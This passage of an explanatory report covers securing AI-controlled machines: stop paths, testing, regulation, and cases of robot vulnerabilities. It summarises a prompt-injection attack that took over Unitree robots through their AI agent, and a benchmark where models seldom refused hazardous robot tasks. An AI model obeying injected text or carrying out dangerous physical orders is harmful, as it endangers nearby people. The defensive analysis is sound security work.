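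An AI controller has access to the command it meant to send and a camera view of what happened next, both of which a network monitor usually lacks. It may also be able to interpret an alarm in context. For example, a capable model can see that a road is icy, and a large residual there is much weaker evidence of tampering than it would be on a dry road.

Its main weakness is that it is slow. The models in *DrivingBench* typically took too long between commands to counter the one-degree attack above, which could move a car to the lane line in about two seconds. An AI controller that slow can't be the first line of defence for steering, but it is better suited to problems that develop over minutes, such as steering that gradually becomes less responsive.

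A controller that detects tampering also has to change what it does. Ma and colleagues observe that embodied AI systems often commit to aggressive actions under high uncertainty instead of slowing down, looking again or deferring the action. One reason is that the software rarely passes uncertainty from perception to planning. Developers can train and test for caution, for instance by making a simulated machine respond incorrectly to commands and checking whether the model slows down.

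If the controller concludes that the machine isn't obeying, it can stop issuing commands and call for help. Both steps depend on parts that the attacker may control:

- Silence stops the machine only if a timer further down the path brakes when commands cease. An attacker who is sending false commands can keep that timer satisfied unless it counts only commands with valid tags. An attacker on the controller's own computer may be able to produce those tags too.
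- A call for help needs a link that the attacker can't block, such as a separate radio with its own power supply.
- The controller needs at least one sensor that the attacker hasn't falsified.

The same limits apply to shutdown. AI safety researchers want models that accept being switched off, but a model's willingness removes only one obstacle to stopping the machine. If an operator orders a stop and the model sends a speed command of zero, an attacker who replaces that command on its way to the motor can keep the machine moving. Ending the model's program wouldn't stop the attacker's commands, which don't come from the model, and it could remove the only component resisting the attack.

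A stop circuit that bypasses the model works even if the model would not follow a stop command or has been compromised, so it is one of the few protections that help equally against a misaligned controller and a remote attacker.

### A stop path that doesn't share the command path

The RAVEN II has several ways to stop, and they differ in how much they depend on the control software. A separate safety processor controls brakes that engage when they lose power, so a cut cable stops the arm instead of freeing it. The surgeon can also stop the arm by releasing a foot pedal, but the pedal's status travels over the network to the control software. The emergency button is safer because it also puts the safety processor into its stopped state.

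The control software also sends the safety processor a regular signal that all is well, and stops sending it after detecting an unsafe command. The attack by Alemzadeh and colleagues initially got past this protection because the software had approved the original commands and kept sending the signal while the motors received different commands. This signal can show that the software is running, but not that the motors are following its commands.

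An independent stop needs its own sensor, its own decision logic and its own way of removing power or applying a brake. Many industrial motor drives have a hard-wired input called *safe torque off*, which prevents the drive from turning the motor whatever commands arrive over the network. Engineers can connect it to a button, a door switch or a small monitor that measures the motor's speed directly. An attacker on the network can't override the input if no software setting can disable it.

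Sometimes it is better to brake a machine before cutting its power. The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop removes power immediately, a category 1 stop brakes the machine under power and then removes the power, and a category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and keeps the power on. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops. In a category 1 stop, the motor still follows commands while it brakes, so a separate timer should cut the power at a fixed deadline even if the braking has gone wrong.

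### Carrying on with what still works

Some machines can keep working safely after an alarm. *Detection and Mitigation of False Data Injection Attacks* describes a remotely operated robot with two communication channels in each direction. A monitor compares the robot's position with a model's prediction and selects the channel whose data fits the prediction. This works only if the attacker hasn't compromised both channels, so the channels should use different equipment and, ideally, different networks.

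A controller can also estimate the attacker's effect and cancel it out. *Cyber-Resilient Data-Driven Event-Triggered Secure Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this for attacks on a vehicle's actuators, with a setting for the attack strength it should handle. Setting this too low lets stronger attacks through, while setting it too high makes the vehicle overcautious and may cause its controls to switch rapidly back and forth. Compensation may keep a car in its lane for the few seconds it needs to stop, but it doesn't make it safe to finish the journey, because an attacker who notices the compensation can change the attack.

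Handing control to something simpler is usually safer. In *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016), a CUSUM alarm makes the vehicles switch to human drivers or to a fail-safe controller. A driverless car has no human to take over, so its fallback has to perform a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, which brings the car to a stop in the least dangerous place it can reach.

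The best manoeuvre depends on which parts the monitor still has reason to trust. The responses below are judgements for a driverless car.

| Still trustworthy | Response |
|---|---|
| Everything except the remote link | Disconnect the link and drive to a planned stopping place |
| Steering, brakes and independent sensors, but not the AI driving computer | A backup controller pulls over |
| Brakes and a speed reading | Slow down steadily with the hazard lights on |
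| Only the circuit that cuts power to the motor | Cut the power and let the car roll to a stop |

An attacker who controls more of the machine leaves it with cruder ways to stop. Feng and colleagues propose measuring a machine's ability to recover by deliberately causing faults, then recording how often its fallback routines succeed and how long they take. Timing matters because detection, decision and manoeuvre must all finish before the attack can cause harm.

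### When stopping is dangerous

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, has a car slow down in its lane during a minimal-risk manoeuvre, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². Stopping from a motorway speed of 30 m/s at that rate takes 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres. The car then stands in a traffic lane, where an inattentive driver may hit it. Reaching the hard shoulder is much better, but it requires working steering and a clear view of the next lane.

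Pulling over can be the wrong choice too. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi's software misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Nobody had attacked the car. Its fallback was reasonable for a different kind of crash, but staying still would have been safer in this one.

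**Walking robots.** A robot on wheels usually stays upright without power, but a two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its motors. If an emergency stop cuts their power, the robot can fall on the person who pressed the button. It needs a few seconds of controlled movement to kneel or sit, which an attacker who controls the leg motors can prevent. Brakes that lock the joints reduce the risk of collapse, but the robot can still topple with its joints locked.

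**Power grids.** Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment, so switching off one power station can endanger the others. In August 2019 lightning struck a British transmission line, and a wind farm and a gas-fired power station lost output almost at the same time. Protective equipment also disconnected many small generators, which made the shortage worse. The grid automatically cut off about 1.1 million customers to prevent a wider collapse. An AI controller that shut down its plant whenever it suspected tampering could cause the kind of failure an attacker wanted. It is often safer to hold the output steady and hand control to local operators.

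Designers have to choose a safe state for each machine and situation, because stopping when in doubt isn't always safe. The right choice may change within seconds. A surgical robot can stop harmlessly before its instruments enter the patient, but not in the middle of a cut.

### When attackers use the stop

An attacker can use any stop function to deny people the use of the machine. In experiments for *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), a single packet of bad data triggered the RAVEN II's emergency stop. According to Alemzadeh and colleagues, the safety software had detected commands that would have sent too much current to the motors, and stopping prevented harm to the patient. The protection worked as intended, but it also let an attacker make the robot unusable. A robot dog with an exposed stop command has a similar weakness.

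A detector can give attackers a new way to stop a car. If any suspicious message triggers a stop, an attacker who can't forge a steering command can still halt the car by sending obvious nonsense. This takes far less skill than taking control, and the attacker could do it to a whole fleet at once.

If every stop required authentication, a lost key or a mismatched counter could block a genuine emergency stop, so it makes more sense to treat local and remote stops differently. A physical button on the machine should need no authentication, since anyone close enough to press it may be in danger. A remote stop should need a valid tag, and it should start a minimal-risk manoeuvre instead of cutting the power. Someone who steals the key could then make a car pull over, but not brake hard in fast traffic.

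Restarting needs stricter rules than stopping. The AI controller should be able to request a stop but not cancel one, because an attacker who had compromised it could otherwise release the brakes. To avoid stranding a car after every false message, a fleet operator could allow a remote restart after a minor alarm, once the car has checked its own software. The operator would then send a technician only when there is evidence of tampering with the brakes, the steering or the driving computer.

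## Testing the protection and keeping it current

Fleet operators, insurers and plant managers often have to decide whether a machine's protection is adequate when they didn't design it. They need specific claims that a test could disprove, and test results from the machine itself.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

In the table, a "hostile" computer is one that an attacker fully controls, including the use of its keys.

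| Claim | Evidence needed | Pass criterion | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remotely reachable unit can command the actuators, except through permitted requests to the controller | A network diagram that someone has compared with the real wiring; a penetration test that starts with full control of each connected unit | Only messages on the allow-list cross, and no connected unit can change the gateway's software or list | An unlisted message crosses, or testers find a unit on both networks that the diagram omits |
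| The actuators' control units refuse unauthenticated commands | Bench tests with missing, wrong, replayed and delayed tags, in every operating mode and just after a restart | The actuator doesn't move, the unit logs the refusal, and genuine commands still work | Any movement; an override left on; genuine commands locked out after a burst of false ones |
| The safety filter holds when the controller's computer is hostile | Test equipment takes that computer's place, with its valid keys, and sends the most dangerous commands it can | Measured motion stays within the limits, and the computer can't change the filter's code or settings | Motion beyond a limit, or a limit that relies on a speed reading from the controller |
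| The stop path works independently | Stop tests while the controller's computer keeps commanding motion, and again with the network cut | The machine reaches its safe state within a stated distance and stays there until someone resets it | The stop needs a working network or controller, or the machine restarts by itself |

The stop test needs a number before anyone runs it. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second and must stop within 1 metre. Its stopping distance is

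*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*b*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking and *b* the deceleration. If *b* is 4 m/s² and the delay is 0.1 seconds, the robot stops in 0.7 metres and passes. With a delay of 0.3 seconds it needs 1.1 metres and fails, although its brakes are just as strong.

One successful stop is little evidence that the stop is reliable. If it works in *n* independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so 300 stops without a failure support a rate below 1%. This reasoning applies to random faults, such as worn relays, but not to an attacker who searches for the one input that fails. The other three claims therefore need tests aimed at likely weak points rather than hundreds of repetitions of an ordinary test.

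How strict to be depends on the harm the TARA identified. A fenced robot arm with an authentication weakness could reasonably keep working if the operator unplugs its remote link until the supplier fixes the weakness. A driverless bus shouldn't carry passengers if either of the last two claims fails, because little else limits what a compromised controller could do.

### Why the model's evaluation scores don't count

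Behavioural evaluations of the AI model measure whether it chooses good commands. A buyer should want to see them, but they are not evidence for any claim in the table, even if a developer offers them as such. The same model would get the same score in a car with a well-designed gateway and in one with its entertainment unit wired straight to the brakes, because the evaluations do not test the wiring.

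A result *E* supports a claim *C* only if *E* is more likely when *C* is true than when it is false. Here the two probabilities are equal:

P(*E* | *C*) = P(*E* | not *C*)

By Bayes' theorem, learning the score then leaves the probability of *C* unchanged, whether the score is perfect or poor.

A buyer learns far more from a direct test of the network than from evidence that the company tested its model thoroughly. Thorough model testing may be a slight reason to trust that the company tests its network too, but different teams or suppliers often build the model and the network.

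Evaluations on the real machine have the same limit if they leave the command path intact. Even a test of whether the model notices tampering can't show whether the brakes would reject a false message. A survey led by researchers at the National University of Singapore, also titled *Physical AI*, similarly distinguishes evidence about a robot's behaviour from the mechanisms that constrain it.

### What each test method can show

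In a *design review*, engineers who didn't build the machine read its network diagrams, allow-lists, key inventory and update procedure, and trace every route from an outside connection to an actuator. This is the cheapest of the four methods and the only one that works before anyone has written code or built a prototype. Reviewers can find a missing protection, or a backup that shares a part with the system it backs up. They can't tell from documents whether the factory built what the diagrams show, so they should also check some connections on a real machine.

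Testers carrying out an *authorised penetration test* need written permission from everyone whose systems they touch, which for a connected car may include a cloud provider and a mobile operator. They should use test accounts, not customers' accounts, and a test vehicle kept off public roads. If they fail to break in, that shows only that they didn't find a route in the time they had, so their report should state how long they worked and what access they started with.

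The access testers start with strongly affects how much time they can spend on the gateway. If they spend eight of their ten weeks getting into the entertainment unit, they have only two left. The first claim is about what an attacker can do after taking over such a unit, so the manufacturer can give the testers control of it on the first day.

*Fault injection* at the actuator boundary replaces everything above the actuator with test equipment. Engineers mount the steering unit and its motor on a bench, with a load in place of the tyres. They send commands that are too large, late, repeated or contradictory, omit expected commands, and falsify the readings the unit receives. A separate sensor measures the movement, since the unit's own report could be wrong. These tests give the most direct evidence about the filter and the authentication, because the result doesn't depend on how an attacker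 got that far. A complete car may have other units that can command the same motor by routes the bench lacks, so engineers should repeat the less dangerous tests on a whole vehicle.

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input. It suits small components. A limiter that compares a 16-bit command with the previous one has 2³² possible input pairs, about 4.3 billion. A computer running a million tests a second could try them all in 72 minutes. If the limiter also takes a 16-bit speed reading, the total rises to 2⁴⁸ and the same computer would need almost nine years, whereas one proof can cover every case.

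A safety proof depends on its assumptions. Engineers might prove that a filter's output never exceeds the limit for the current speed, but the machine is still unsafe if the speed reading is false or another unit can command the motor directly. Penetration tests and fault injection can check those assumptions.

A buyer who can afford only one test of the finished machine should probably choose fault injection in which the controller's computer is hostile. A machine that passes limits the harm that a remote attacker, a tricked model or a misaligned model can do.

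### Reports, fixes and the end of support

Researchers will keep finding flaws after the tests, and the manufacturer needs to hear about them before criminals do. It should publish a contact for reports, promise not to sue people who follow its rules, and answer quickly. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the manufacturer first and they agree on when to publish, which gives owners time to install a fix. A buyer can ask how many reports the manufacturer received last year and how long the fixes took. If it received none, researchers may not have known where to send them.

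Owners are exposed until the manufacturer writes a fix and it is installed on their machines. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 machines waits 30 days for a fix and an average of 60 more for installation. The total exposure is 900,000 machine-days. Halving the installation time would cut that by 300,000, compared with 150,000 for halving the writing time. Installation took months for many of the recalled Jeeps.

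A rushed update to a braking unit could do more harm than the flaw it was meant to fix. Manufacturers can limit this risk by updating a small part of the fleet first. Until the whole fleet is updated, operators need a way to switch off the vulnerable link.

Many machines outlast their support. *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, by the compliance-software company IBF Solutions, says machines often last 20 years or more, so a machine that gets only five years of updates could be unprotected for 15. Before buying, an operator should find out whether the machine works with its remote link physically removed, and who could issue replacement keys if the manufacturer closed. If the machine can't run safely offline, the operator should plan to retire it when support ends.

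### What to test again after a change

A bench test that treats the controller's computer as hostile remains valid when the AI model changes, if nothing else has changed, because it already covers the worst commands any model could send. The developer still has to repeat the behavioural evaluations. *Physical AI* treats newly trained weights as candidates that need validation before release, and notes that releasing them doesn't by itself activate them on a robot. An operator can use the time between release and activation for its own checks.

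A model update often brings other changes. A slower model may trip a command timer, and one with a new web tool gives outsiders another way in. If the new model runs into the filter's limits more often, staff may be tempted to loosen them. The operator should therefore compare the full list of software, permissions and settings before and after the update.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
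| New model, with the same tools, permissions and surrounding software | Behavioural evaluations and command timing |
| New app, remote feature or cloud provider | Every route that it opens towards the actuators |
| New gateway or control-unit software | The allow-list, authentication, and refusal of older software |
| Replacement motor, brake or sensor | Fault injection, stopping distance and the new part's keys |
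| New keys or cryptographic algorithm | Authentication, including refusal of the old keys or algorithm |

Manufacturers should automate as many of these tests as they can, or the cost of retesting will discourage them from releasing small security fixes.

### What the law requires as of December 2026

The rules depend on the type of machine. The dates below for Regulation 155 come from VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, and those for the Cyber Resilience Act come from NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

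| Rule | Machines covered | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Cars, vans, lorries and buses | All new vehicles in the EU since July 2024; for Regulation 155, new types in Great Britain since June 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected products, but not cars | Reporting since 11 September 2026; other duties from December 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, including industrial robots, but not ordinary road vehicles | From 20 January 2027 |
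| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published in 2025; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |

*UN Regulation No. 155* (UNECE, 2025) requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find and treat risks. The certificate lasts at most three years, and each vehicle type also needs its own approval. The approval authority checks documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, focusing on risks the manufacturer rated as high. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer did too little testing or left an identified risk untreated. Every manufacturer must consider a set of threats that includes malicious CAN messages, stolen update keys and abuse of servers by staff.

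The duties continue until no vehicle of the type is in use. The manufacturer has to monitor for attacks, report at least once a year and notify the authority of changes that affect security. The authority then decides whether to test again. The regulation doesn't specify whether a new AI model counts as such a change.

It also requires fixes only within "a reasonable timeframe". Each country's authority chooses its own minimum performance levels and has to share them with the others. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, so they have to pass security requirements on to their suppliers. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a German paper from May on what happens when a manufacturer shuts down and can't meet its duties to vehicles already on the road.

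**UN Regulation 156** covers vehicle software updates. Manufacturers must protect the authenticity and integrity of each update and assess whether it affects safety or the vehicle's approval. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The regulation doesn't require manufacturers to keep offering updates.

Before the Cyber Resilience Act, companies' disclosure of vulnerabilities was mainly voluntary, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). Manufacturers now have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents through an online platform, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix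 becoming available. For an incident, it is due within a month of the notification. These duties also cover products already on the market.

The reporting duty does not cover serious flaws that nobody has yet exploited. The national response team that receives a report can, in exceptional circumstances, delay sharing it with other countries' teams, according to the European Commission.

From December 2027, new products must also protect commands, programs and settings against unauthorised changes. Manufacturers will have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless they expect the product to be used for less time. Most will be able to assess their own products, so a declaration of conformity won't necessarily mean that an outsider has tested them.

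Of the four laws, the **Machinery Regulation** is the most specific about attacks on control systems. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, not lead to a hazardous situation. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after someone has given a stop command, and a failed wireless connection must not create a hazard.

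The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any changes to it. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* stresses that this includes authorised changes. Operators can use this evidence to check that the machine still runs the software that passed the tests. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. An AI controller therefore may not loosen its own safety filter in a way that could create a hazard.

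The regulation doesn't define how skilled an attacker a manufacturer should foresee. A planned European standard, EN 50742, would help by setting four security levels, from completely isolated machines to those where an attack is highly likely. Manufacturers could follow the method in EN 50742 or the existing industrial security standards, IEC 62443. IBF Solutions reports that the final draft of EN 50742 was still out for a vote on 5 October 2026. Some higher-risk machines will need an independent assessment if their manufacturers haven't fully applied a suitable standard, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

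In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked for more time because the standards were late and the Cyber Resilience Act would force them to go through compliance twice. CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’* reports that European trade unions opposed a delay because of the danger that cyberattacks and remote interference pose to workers. In April the Commission foresaw no delay, and the January date still stood in early November. The industry's complaint about timing is fair, since even publication in October would have left manufacturers only about three months to apply the standard. But machines sold during a delay could stay in use for decades without the required protection.

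According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a July 2026 law moved the detailed requirements for AI that performs safety functions out of the EU's AI Act, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them to the Machinery Regulation.

The first part of ISO 10218:2025, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has one cybersecurity clause for the robot's design and another for its instruction handbook. The design clause is less than a page long. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists cybersecurity among the additions since the 2011 edition, but only where it affects the safety of industrial robots. The standard doesn't cover household humanoids or delivery robots.

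### Does an approved process make a secure product?

The main criticism of Regulation 155 is that a company can have good procedures and still sell a vulnerable car. A management certificate is evidence about the company rather than the car, and much of the approval is based on documents. The Jeep case supports this criticism because a penetration test had found the open port 18 months before the older vehicles received a fix.

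Defenders of Regulation 155 can reply that it also requires tests on an actual vehicle, and that no test at approval could guarantee security for the next 15 years. Attack methods change, so a manufacturer's ability to find and repair flaws may matter more than one good test result at approval.

The reply justifies regulating processes, but approval doesn't prove that a product is secure. The authority tests only a sample, chosen largely from the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. If the manufacturer overlooked or underrated a route to the brakes, the sample may not include it.

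A buyer can reasonably treat approval as a minimum and ask for the test reports behind it. If the reports don't cover the four claims, the buyer can make the missing tests a condition of the contract. A manufacturer that wants to keep its design secret could have an independent laboratory run the tests and share only the pass criteria, the results and the exact versions tested.

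## Applying the lessons to robots

Robots need the same protections as cars, and researchers have been finding weaknesses in robots for almost as long as they have in cars. The security company IOActive (2026) says its researchers found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in more than a dozen robots in 2017. They exploited some of these vulnerabilities on collaborative robots, which are industrial arms built to work beside people. But a robot's computers and body differ from a car's, which makes some protections harder to apply.

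### What is different about a robot

A modern car splits its functions across several networks, often with a gateway between them. Many robots have a flat network, on which every computer can reach every other, so an attacker who takes over the camera computer can send messages to the motor computer without getting past a gateway.

The middleware that carries those messages is often open too, because developers have to switch on its security themselves, for example with SROS2. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes robots from Mobile Industrial Robots whose ROS middleware was fully accessible from their wired ports. By exploiting another flaw, an attacker could also reach it wirelessly and take control of the whole robot. The cause was a bad configuration that the right settings could correct.

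GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020) describes a robot's safety controller with a default login that let people disable its safety features. A speed limit or an emergency stop gives little protection if an intruder can look up the password of the computer that enforces it.

An AI-run robot often has one computer for the AI model, which needs a lot of processing power, and another for movement, which has to update the motors hundreds of times a second. The two exchange messages constantly. The movement computer commands every joint, so an intruder who reaches it controls the whole body. By contrast, a car's brakes and steering have separate control units, and in the 2015 Jeep hack, the car's safety systems blocked some dangerous requests sent through the compromised radio.

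A two-legged robot also has no passive safe state, because it can fall when its motors lose power. A simple model treats it as a weight balanced on a stiff leg of length *l*. If nothing corrects a small lean *θ*₀, it grows as

*θ* = *θ*₀ cosh(*t*/√(*l*/*g*))

where *t* is time, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. With a leg of 0.7 metres, a lean of 1 degree reaches 30 degrees in about 1.1 seconds. A real robot can take a step to catch itself, unless an attacker controls its legs. A monitor that needs a full second to be sure of an attack may therefore leave no time for the robot to kneel.

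Limits are also harder to set for a humanoid robot than for a car. A filter in a car can cap the steering according to speed, but whether a knee movement is safe depends on the position of every other joint. A humanoid can fall over even if each joint stays within its range. Tight limits on the legs would also make falls more likely, because a robot that trips has to move a leg quickly to recover. Designers could strictly limit the speed and force of the arms and give the legs more freedom, but an attacker could still make the robot walk into someone or fall on them.

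In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine humanoids carrying coffee to the residents of a care home in 2036. A humanoid that fell there could injure someone as badly as one that struck them. A wheeled robot with a heavy base would avoid much of that danger, and for many indoor jobs it is probably the better choice until humanoids have a dependable way to stop.

### AI models are already controlling humanoids

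In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose AI models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The same month, Google DeepMind announced its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) model. In a proof of concept, a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

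These results show that AI models are becoming useful controllers for machines that can hurt people, but neither result is evidence about security. The simulated humanoid had no radio or motor wiring to attack, and the success rate on the production line measures how well a robot works when nobody interferes.

A saboteur could hide behind a robot's ordinary failures. Suppose a robot normally fails 4% of its attempts and an attacker spoils another two in every hundred. A supervisor who compared only failure rates would need roughly 700 attempts to have an 80% chance of noticing, even if they accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm. Comparing each command with the motion that followed could reveal the sabotage much sooner.

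Operators also can't count on the models to refuse harmful orders. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three AI systems controlled real two-armed robots and were repeatedly asked to perform five hazardous tasks. The 300 trials produced only 22 explicit refusals, and 20 of those came from one model on one task. This suggests that an attacker who steals an operator's login could often ask for something dangerous without the model refusing, though the robots didn't necessarily complete the task in the other 278 trials. Popular AI calls refusal a weak physical safety boundary and argues that the machine needs limits of its own.

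### Unitree's Bluetooth flaws, 2025 and 2026

Unitree, a Chinese company, makes comparatively affordable walking robots. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes it as the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

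The researchers got in through the feature that owners use to connect a new robot to Wi-Fi. The robots checked that setup messages came from an authorised user, but every robot used the same built-in keys for this check, and Makris had already published them. The researchers' demonstration only restarted the robot, but Makris warned that an attacker could also hide software that starts with the robot and stops the owner from installing new firmware, including a fix. An infected robot could find and infect others within range without anyone's help.

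According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, all Unitree models run firmware derived from one codebase, which explains how a single flaw could affect both robot dogs and humanoids. Similarly, in the Jeep case, one supplier's radio exposed several brands of car.

The researchers contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, accused the company of ignoring earlier warnings too. He advised owners to connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to disable Bluetooth, but said that really securing a robot requires hacking it.

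In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take over the G1 EDU, a separate model of the humanoid. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), each gave full control of the locomotion computer, which runs the robot's movement. One attack started from a nearby network and the other from Bluetooth.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, shows how weak the boundary was on the network route, where an open bridge let outsiders send messages into the robot's internal messaging system without logging in. The Bluetooth route again went through the Wi-Fi setup feature, where a programming error let an attacker run commands on the locomotion computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) rates that flaw high in severity and confirms that an attacker did not need to pair with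 the robot.

The 2025 Bluetooth attack got past authentication because the robots used the same setup keys. In the 2026 attack, Laflamme needed key material for the particular robot, but Unitree's cloud service would supply it to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. Giving each machine its own key helps only if the server that holds the keys checks that the requester is entitled to the key.

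Unitree responded better the second time. It added the ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and the check stopped the Bluetooth attack as he had demonstrated it. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that is said to block the attack. It also reports that Laflamme praised the company's security team and received $6,700 in rewards. He has not tested the new firmware.

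Laflamme also thought the Bluetooth attack could spread between robots, though he tested this on only two G1s in one room. He demonstrated control of the computer that moves the robot, which is very close to controlling the motors. Limits inside the motor drives might still have blocked some dangerous movements, but his work doesn't establish whether the G1 has such limits.

### When the robot's own AI is the way in

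Another team had shown that an attacker could start with the AI itself. At the December 2025 congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented "Skynet Starter Kit", a study of Unitree's robots. They gained full control of a robot's underlying computer system through its AI agent by using *prompt injection*, giving an AI model text or speech that it wrongly treats as instructions to follow.

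This case combines an attack on the model with an attack beneath it. The intruder first changes what the model does, so that the issued command, *u*, is wrong. Once the intruder controls the system, the model can go back to choosing good commands while the intruder replaces them on the way to the motors. An evaluator who tested only the model after the break-in might find nothing wrong with it. Training the model to resist the original trick would stop later attackers from using it, but would not remove an intruder who was already inside.

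A robot's network security depends partly on how well its model resists manipulation. Designers can limit the damage when that resistance fails by giving the agent a short list of actions, such as walking to a place or picking up an object, and no way to run system commands. The agent should also run on a different computer from the safety filter, so that a tricked model can't change the filter.

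The team also found security flaws in Bluetooth and two other communication channels, and used a weakness in Unitree's cloud service to take over any G1 connected to the internet. While these flaws remained, making the agent harder to trick would not have lowered the overall risk much.

They also altered the robots' software to unlock movements that Unitree had blocked on consumer models such as the G1 AIR. This shows that the restrictions were in software that a person with enough control of the robot could change. It doesn't prove that anyone can remove the robot's safety limits, because Unitree may have blocked some of these movements for commercial reasons. Removing a safety limit creates the same danger whether an owner does it deliberately or an intruder does it secretly.

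### A patrol robot that didn't ask for a login

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics. In July 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) listed three high-severity flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app.

Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login. From there they could watch its cameras, move the robot and trigger its emergency stop. A second flaw let someone with a modified version of the app join a session unnoticed while the real operator was still connected. The third let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

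The attacker in the third case could also block a stop command sent over the same link, so the operator needs a separate radio or a button on the robot. Reaching a button on a moving robot of this size could be dangerous, so the separate radio is more important here than for a machine bolted to the floor.

All three flaws require the attacker to be on the robot's local network, so they don't let someone in another country steer the robot. The robot's other connections could matter, though. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), which records an earlier Vision 60 flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, notes that people can connect to the robot remotely over both Wi-Fi and the mobile network.

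When INCIBE published the advisory, it had received no report of a solution, and it marked all three flaws as not exploited. An operator can restrict who joins the robot's Wi-Fi, but this protects the robot only from people outside that network. A contractor's infected laptop on the same network could still reach the administration page.

### One vacuum cleaner's certificate

A robot vacuum can't do much physical harm, but a flaw in Shark's vacuums shows how one weakness can expose a whole fleet. Each vacuum had a digital certificate that proved its identity to the company's cloud service. A researcher known as tokay0 found that he could use a certificate taken from one vacuum to send commands to others in the same cloud region. He took control of a second vacuum he had bought. On models with the necessary hardware, he could reach the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

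The service authenticated each vacuum correctly, but its authorisation rules let that vacuum command other people's machines. Longer keys or better signatures would have made no difference. A rule that each vacuum could send and receive only its own messages would have contained the damage.

In 24 hours of watching one region, the researcher saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, and about 674,000 of the machines responded in a way that suggested they had the command feature. He didn't take control of them. An attacker who could have commanded even 1% of them would have reached more than 6,700 homes.

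On 17 July, James (2026) reported in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* that the flaw was still open, although the researcher had told the company about it in March. According to the researcher, the company fixed it three days after that report. Because the fix was in the cloud, owners didn't have to install anything. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

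A cloud service can deliver a repair to every machine within hours, but a mistake in the service can expose them all just as quickly. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (October 2026) described a similar failure at a smaller company. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all of its active robots. Neither company's robots are strong enough to injure many people. A company that sells humanoids and manages them through the same kind of service would take a much larger risk.

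### What the new database counts

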